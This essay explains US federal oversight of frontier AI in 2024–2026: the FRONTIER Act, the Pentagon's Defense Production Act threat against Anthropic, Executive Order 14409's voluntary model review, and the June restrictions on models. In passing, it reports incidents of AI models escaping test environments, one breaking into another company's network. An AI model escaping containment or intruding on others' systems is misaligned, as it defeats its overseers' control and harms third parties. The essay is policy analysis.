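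Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI, which had considered Biden's use of the Defense Production Act defensible, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but did not want it to pass without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

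Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and borrows the states' published frameworks, quarterly summaries and 72-hour incident reports. It fills several of their gaps:

- Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident whether or not anyone is hurt.
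- Help with a "cyber weapon" counts as a catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department receives an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.
- A developer counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million.

The spending test would cover many heavily funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses, but not those that have earned almost nothing. Villasenor's objection would apply to the unredacted copies, because a federal agency would again hold details of each company's defenses.

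Large developers would also have to register every year and pay for an annual audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if dangerous models could later be built with less compute.

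The bill does not require notice of individual training runs or reports on clusters. Unlike Section 4.2, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The developer could challenge the order in court.

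In return, states could not impose new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he preferred this approach to a "fifty-state patchwork". Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of AI companies, had been concerned about the June draft, but in a statement carried by Capitol Releases she praised the bill for its narrower preemption and strong auditing rules.

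The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By September, senators were negotiating a tougher draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither has become law, and bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then hold both chambers, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think this could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

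### Did the critics support a statute?

Two years after his exchange with Raimondo, Obernolte sponsored a bill with the same compute threshold as Section 4.2 and much heavier duties. His objection in 2024 was evidently to how Biden had imposed the duties, not to making developers report. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who also sponsored the bill, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week.

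Most of the campaign's other leaders had less of a record of supporting a federal reporting duty. McMorris Rodgers left Congress in January 2025, before any of these bills appeared. None of the free-market groups that led the campaign is known to have endorsed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and the measure that Thierer backed in 2025 would have blocked state duties without creating a federal one. This was consistent with what he had said in 2024, since a person can believe that only Congress may impose a reporting duty and still hope that it never does. For some critics, then, the appeal to Congress was an argument about who had the power to act, and they would not have supported the same duties in a statute.

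## How did federal oversight of frontier models return in 2026, and how did earlier critics respond?

Thirteen months after Trump ended the reporting duties, his Defense Secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against an AI company. By the end of June 2026, the administration had also ordered the creation of a voluntary program for examining new models and had briefly forced two of them off the market. None of these actions revived Section 4.2 or its compute threshold.

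### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that barred their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted all his department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". He warned that he would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if Anthropic refused.

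Rozenshtein, who analyzed the threat the next day, thought Hegseth probably meant Title I. Section 705 requires a company to answer questions but leaves it in control of its product, whereas Title I covers the product itself. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept government orders, and he can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. The government has barely used this allocation power since the Korean War, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let the president use it.

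Hegseth could have demanded Claude without the contractual limits, or demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. In either case, a court would have had to decide whether the government was getting an existing product on new terms or a product Anthropic did not make. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the limits is the same model, and Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service it sells. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad language about conditions favoured the government on this point. A demand for retraining would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Commerce Department's regulations by default let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. It would also have raised the unsettled question of whether a developer's training choices are protected speech.

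Biden's order was a precedent for applying the DPA to AI, but Hegseth could have made the same threat without it. Anthropic was already a defense supplier, and the government regularly uses Title I to buy software.

At the March 2024 hearing, Chilson had complained that Biden offered "no limiting principle", and Huddleston had warned that people with other views would inherit the power. The threat supports Huddleston's warning more than Chilson's complaint. A new administration did turn to the act, for a purpose that many of Biden's supporters would have opposed. But section 705 would not have allowed the demand, and the administration appears to have relied on a different title, with its own wording and with limits that made the demand's legality doubtful.

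Rozenshtein also argued, more helpfully for the critics, that Hegseth did not need to win in court. A company that defies a DPA order risks criminal penalties, so a credible threat might be enough to change its behavior. A vaguely worded power can have this effect even if a judge would not uphold its use.

Anthropic did not give in. The administration then designated it a "supply chain risk", and by August the two sides were in federal court over the label. Rozenshtein had already noted that the label was hard to reconcile with a DPA order, which would imply that Anthropic's technology was essential to the military.

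The Senate's August text of the stopgap spending law would have extended the DPA beyond September 2026. A new expiry date alone would not limit how a president could use the act on AI companies. Such a limit would require tighter definitions of the kind Kimbrell and Czerniawski requested in 2023.

### Mythos and the limits of the president's authority

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. It gave Mythos to selected organizations first and, after negotiations, to the federal government. Some people dismissed this as publicity, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, direct a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

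Biden had named automated hacking as one of the dangers that Section 4.2 was meant to track. If Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train Mythos, BIS's proposed rule would have required it to give notice of the training run and report the model's test results. Without that rule, officials depended on what the company chose to tell them.

By early May the White House was considering a "review system" that would give the government first access to such models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) asked whether the president could make companies take part. Ball had criticized compute thresholds in 2024 and had since worked as an AI adviser in Trump's White House. Frazier runs an AI law program at the University of Texas and is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, where Chilson heads AI policy.

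They doubted that any of the DPA's titles could support a mandatory review. They described Title VII, which contains Section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the act, and saw its information-gathering power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They concluded that an order to hand over a model for testing "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

Their argument draws on Mehra's brief, but it is stronger against a review system than Mehra's was against Section 4.2. Section 705 expressly mentions reports, but not handing over a product for officials to experiment on. Ball and Frazier blurred this difference when they wrote that Biden had used the act "to require AI model testing".

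Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" period instead. Two or three weeks before a general release, a company would share its model with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. CAISI is the renamed AI Safety Institute and is still part of NIST. If CAISI found that a model put important computer systems at risk, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA's director judged that a serious incident was imminent, CISA could use an existing fund to help public bodies and companies prepare. The plan would not require new legislation. Ball and Frazier expected companies to agree, because the alternatives were a compulsory scheme or blame for an attack they could have foreseen.

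Part of this plan already existed. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced on 5 May, the day their article appeared, that CAISI had signed agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar agreements with NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

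### The abandoned draft and the signed order

The White House invited the heads of five large AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, who had already left his post as White House AI and cryptocurrency czar, had spoken to Trump shortly before. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

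Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, without a ceremony. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described it as a large retreat from a draft that had contained a mandatory 90-day review and reporting requirements similar to Biden's. The May draft, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, does not support this. Its framework was already voluntary, it already included the clause against mandatory licensing, and it did not require developers to report anything.

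The main change was that the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, rightly called the two texts "nearly identical". A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and the voluntary form, and that he and another White House official had pushed for the licensing clause (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*). Only the shorter period was new in June, but Sacks may have won some of the other points in earlier negotiations.

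Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with the government's own computer security. In Section 3, which covers frontier models, Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

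A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which would get it early to strengthen their defenses. Because these partners receive the model before the public does, officials could have it for more than 30 days before the public launch, though news reports often described the period as 30 days before public release.

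| | Section 4.2, October 2023 | Abandoned draft, May 2026 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Over 10^26 training operations, until Commerce set other conditions | A classified threshold for cyber capabilities | A classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security, model weights and red-team results | Access to the model | Access to the model |
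| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Mandatory licensing | None | Expressly not authorized | Expressly not authorized |

Trump's trigger is close to the performance standard that Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation requested in her 2024 comment on BIS's proposed rule. Developers could work out for themselves whether they had passed 10^26 operations, but they cannot run a classified test without the government's help. Most AI company employees have no security clearance, so a model's own developers may not know whether it is covered. The benchmark also leaves out biological weapons and the evasion of human control, which were among Biden's concerns.

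Measuring cyber capability is difficult too. In an assessment published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, its senior fellow for AI, judged that the order's hardest task was defining a covered frontier model. A model that seems unremarkable when officials test it alone could become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks.

Participating companies would share much more than Section 4.2 required, because officials could use the model itself. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies might also face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results, and warned that attackers could target the federal systems holding this information. Villasenor had raised the same concern about the 2023 reports, but companies can now decline to take part.

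The order names no statute as the source of its powers. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the administration would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress to lawfully make the review mandatory.

### Was a voluntary scheme enough?

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order as "an important step in the right direction" but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service said the order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition covered too few models, or if 30 days was too short to find the dangers.

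Some of Trump's allies also wanted mandatory testing. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to require it for the most advanced models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, a Washington security policy think tank, concluded that the administration had little desire to regulate the industry.

Section 4.2 required companies to report, but officials saw only the companies' own accounts of their tests. Under Trump's order, officials could run tests themselves if the developer agreed. Either approach could miss a company that wanted to hide something, though refusing to answer a DPA survey was a crime, whereas developers can legally decline testing under Trump's order. A law could have combined the two by requiring reports and letting officials test the models to check them.

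The government's capacity is a separate problem. While the 90-day draft was under discussion, Chilson pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited this when they questioned whether CAISI had enough staff to review every model waiting during a period that long. The signed order's shorter period means fewer models will be waiting at once, but testers will have less time with each.

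*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the order ruled out mandatory licensing but built much of the structure a mandatory system would need. Sacks had feared this, but the center saw it as a start.

### The June restrictions on new models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department cited national security but did not disclose the specific concern. Officials later described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way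 around the model's safeguards.

Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to a letter from five senators released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June. It said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

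The center called these actions a "stark contradiction" of the June order, but the legal contradiction is less clear. Under the licensing clause, nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory scheme, so the clause does not restrict the government's powers under other laws, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Still, a developer that had relied on the order's promise of a voluntary system could reasonably feel misled.

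McMorris Rodgers feared in 2023 that Section 4.2 would lead to a "permission based approval process". The reporting duties never became one. Export controls came much closer, and they have a different legal basis from the one the campaign spent fifteen months attacking. OpenAI's case resembles the "jawboning" that Thierer described at the 2024 hearing. Officials made a request, and OpenAI complied two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor, with no formal order it could challenge in court.

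The administration may have had good reason to worry about the models, and even the Center for American Progress accepted that the administration's action against Mythos might have been legitimate. Critics more often complained that nobody knew the rules. Saif Khan, who had defended the reporting requirements to McMorris Rodgers in 2023, called the new approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based". In remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted, he blamed officials for dismissing the risks and therefore failing to prepare or hire experts.

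Khan helped run the earlier policy and has an interest in defending it. Still, regular reports on safeguards and hacking tests would have given the Commerce Department two years of results to judge a jailbreak against. No one can know whether officials would have used them well, or whether they would have restricted the models anyway.

### The senators' questions and the unpublished framework

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. They asked how the administration decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which agencies make these decisions and under which laws, what part CAISI plays, and how a company can contest a decision. The administration had 30 days to reply.

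The senators supported oversight of frontier models and described a recent incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. Their objection was partly commercial, because customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may choose a Chinese one. The senators noted that a Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June suspension. One share price is weak evidence, but the incentive to switch is easy to understand. They concluded that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

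On the day of the senators' letter, an official confirmed that the administration had finalized the voluntary framework required by the June order, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials discussed the framework with technology companies the next day. It would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

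The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, so the public did not know which models it covered or who had seen it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the companies that had read it were large, and officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview.

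The order assigns most of the work to security agencies. The Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) lead on frontier models. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role, through NIST, and does not mention CAISI. CAISI still has a role in testing through its own agreements with developers, but the order gives it no power to decide whether a model is covered.

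That decision belongs to the NSA's director. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the same official would set the standard and decide which models met it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggested that independent, government-funded research centers check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without such criteria, a company that officials leave out cannot tell why they did so.

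In February 2024 the Republican attorneys general accused the Biden administration of creating a "governmental black box" around the companies' reports. The senators used nearly the same words in August 2026, when they criticized a "black-box U.S. Government process". The later complaint is stronger, because most of those affected by the 2026 framework have nothing to comment on, whereas Biden's thresholds and BIS's proposed rule were public and companies could dispute specific numbers.

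### Did the critics' standards change with the president?

Chilson applied much the same standard to both orders. In 2024 he had objected to the reporting duties because Biden imposed them without Congress. In June 2026 he welcomed the clause that rejected mandatory licensing and thought the shorter review period gave companies more certainty, but saw significant ambiguities in the order. The voluntary scheme could give officials deeper access to a model than Section 4.2 did, so his approval makes sense only if he had objected mainly to compulsion. His earlier testimony suggests that he had, although Reason reported that he also saw the duties as a sign that Biden cared more about AI's risks than its benefits.

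In 2023, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance repeated Thierer's objection to the use of the DPA. It later judged Trump's order by a similar test, noting that the order did not impose "a heavy-handed review process" like the one for new drugs (Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026)).

Other free-market groups were more critical of the Republican president. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) publishes Truth on the Market, the blog that had run an attack on Biden's order as anticompetitive. ICLE scholar Stout warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that Trump's review could become a bottleneck that only the richest companies could get through. Stout also feared that officials might later use it to "pressure developers on lawful content". The James Madison Institute, a free-market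 think tank in Florida, argued that a White House able to hold up a company's revenue could extract concessions from it, including limits on free speech. The attorneys general had made much the same argument against Biden, but with less reason, because Section 4.2 of his order gave officials no way to hold up a model.

The June restrictions drew stronger objections. In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen, who helps lead the Mercatus Center, wrote that the move could "cripple AI progress." He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, which gave him an interest in the outcome. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that even the administration did not know its requirements. Hammond, from the same think tank, had supported Section 4.2 in 2023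 as a light-touch measure aimed at a few companies. The two positions are compatible because a narrow reporting duty with a published threshold differs greatly from a secret test that a company must pass before release.

Ball has also been fairly consistent. In 2024 he was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and in 2026 he wanted voluntary tests but opposed compulsory ones. Before the June order, he had called the existing system of informal government access "opaque and essentially lawless", according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. He wanted some settled process, whereas Sacks thought even a voluntary one was dangerous.

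The politicians look less consistent. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order because he said it hindered innovation, but his Commerce Department then took two leading American models away from all their users. Rozenshtein noted that Republicans had called Biden's reporting duties "overreach", yet Hegseth was threatening something far more coercive under the same act.

Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt made a similar charge against technology investors. Andreessen and others had protested against Biden's policies and then backed Trump, whose plan Masnick considered more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's (The Week's *AI*). The signed order does not fit that description, because companies can ignore it without penalty. Export controls fit it much better, but they show what the administration was prepared to do, not what the investors wanted when they backed Trump.

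Democrats also changed their emphasis. In March 2024 Connolly had defended Biden for acting while Congress passed nothing. In August 2026 five Democratic senators wanted Congress to write the rules, and the Center for American Progress complained that Trump had acted "without any explicit statutory authority". They had a stronger case than the Republicans of 2024, because Trump's officials had stopped the use of a model and not published their standards. But Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models, which Biden's defenders had treated as a reason for the president to act alone.
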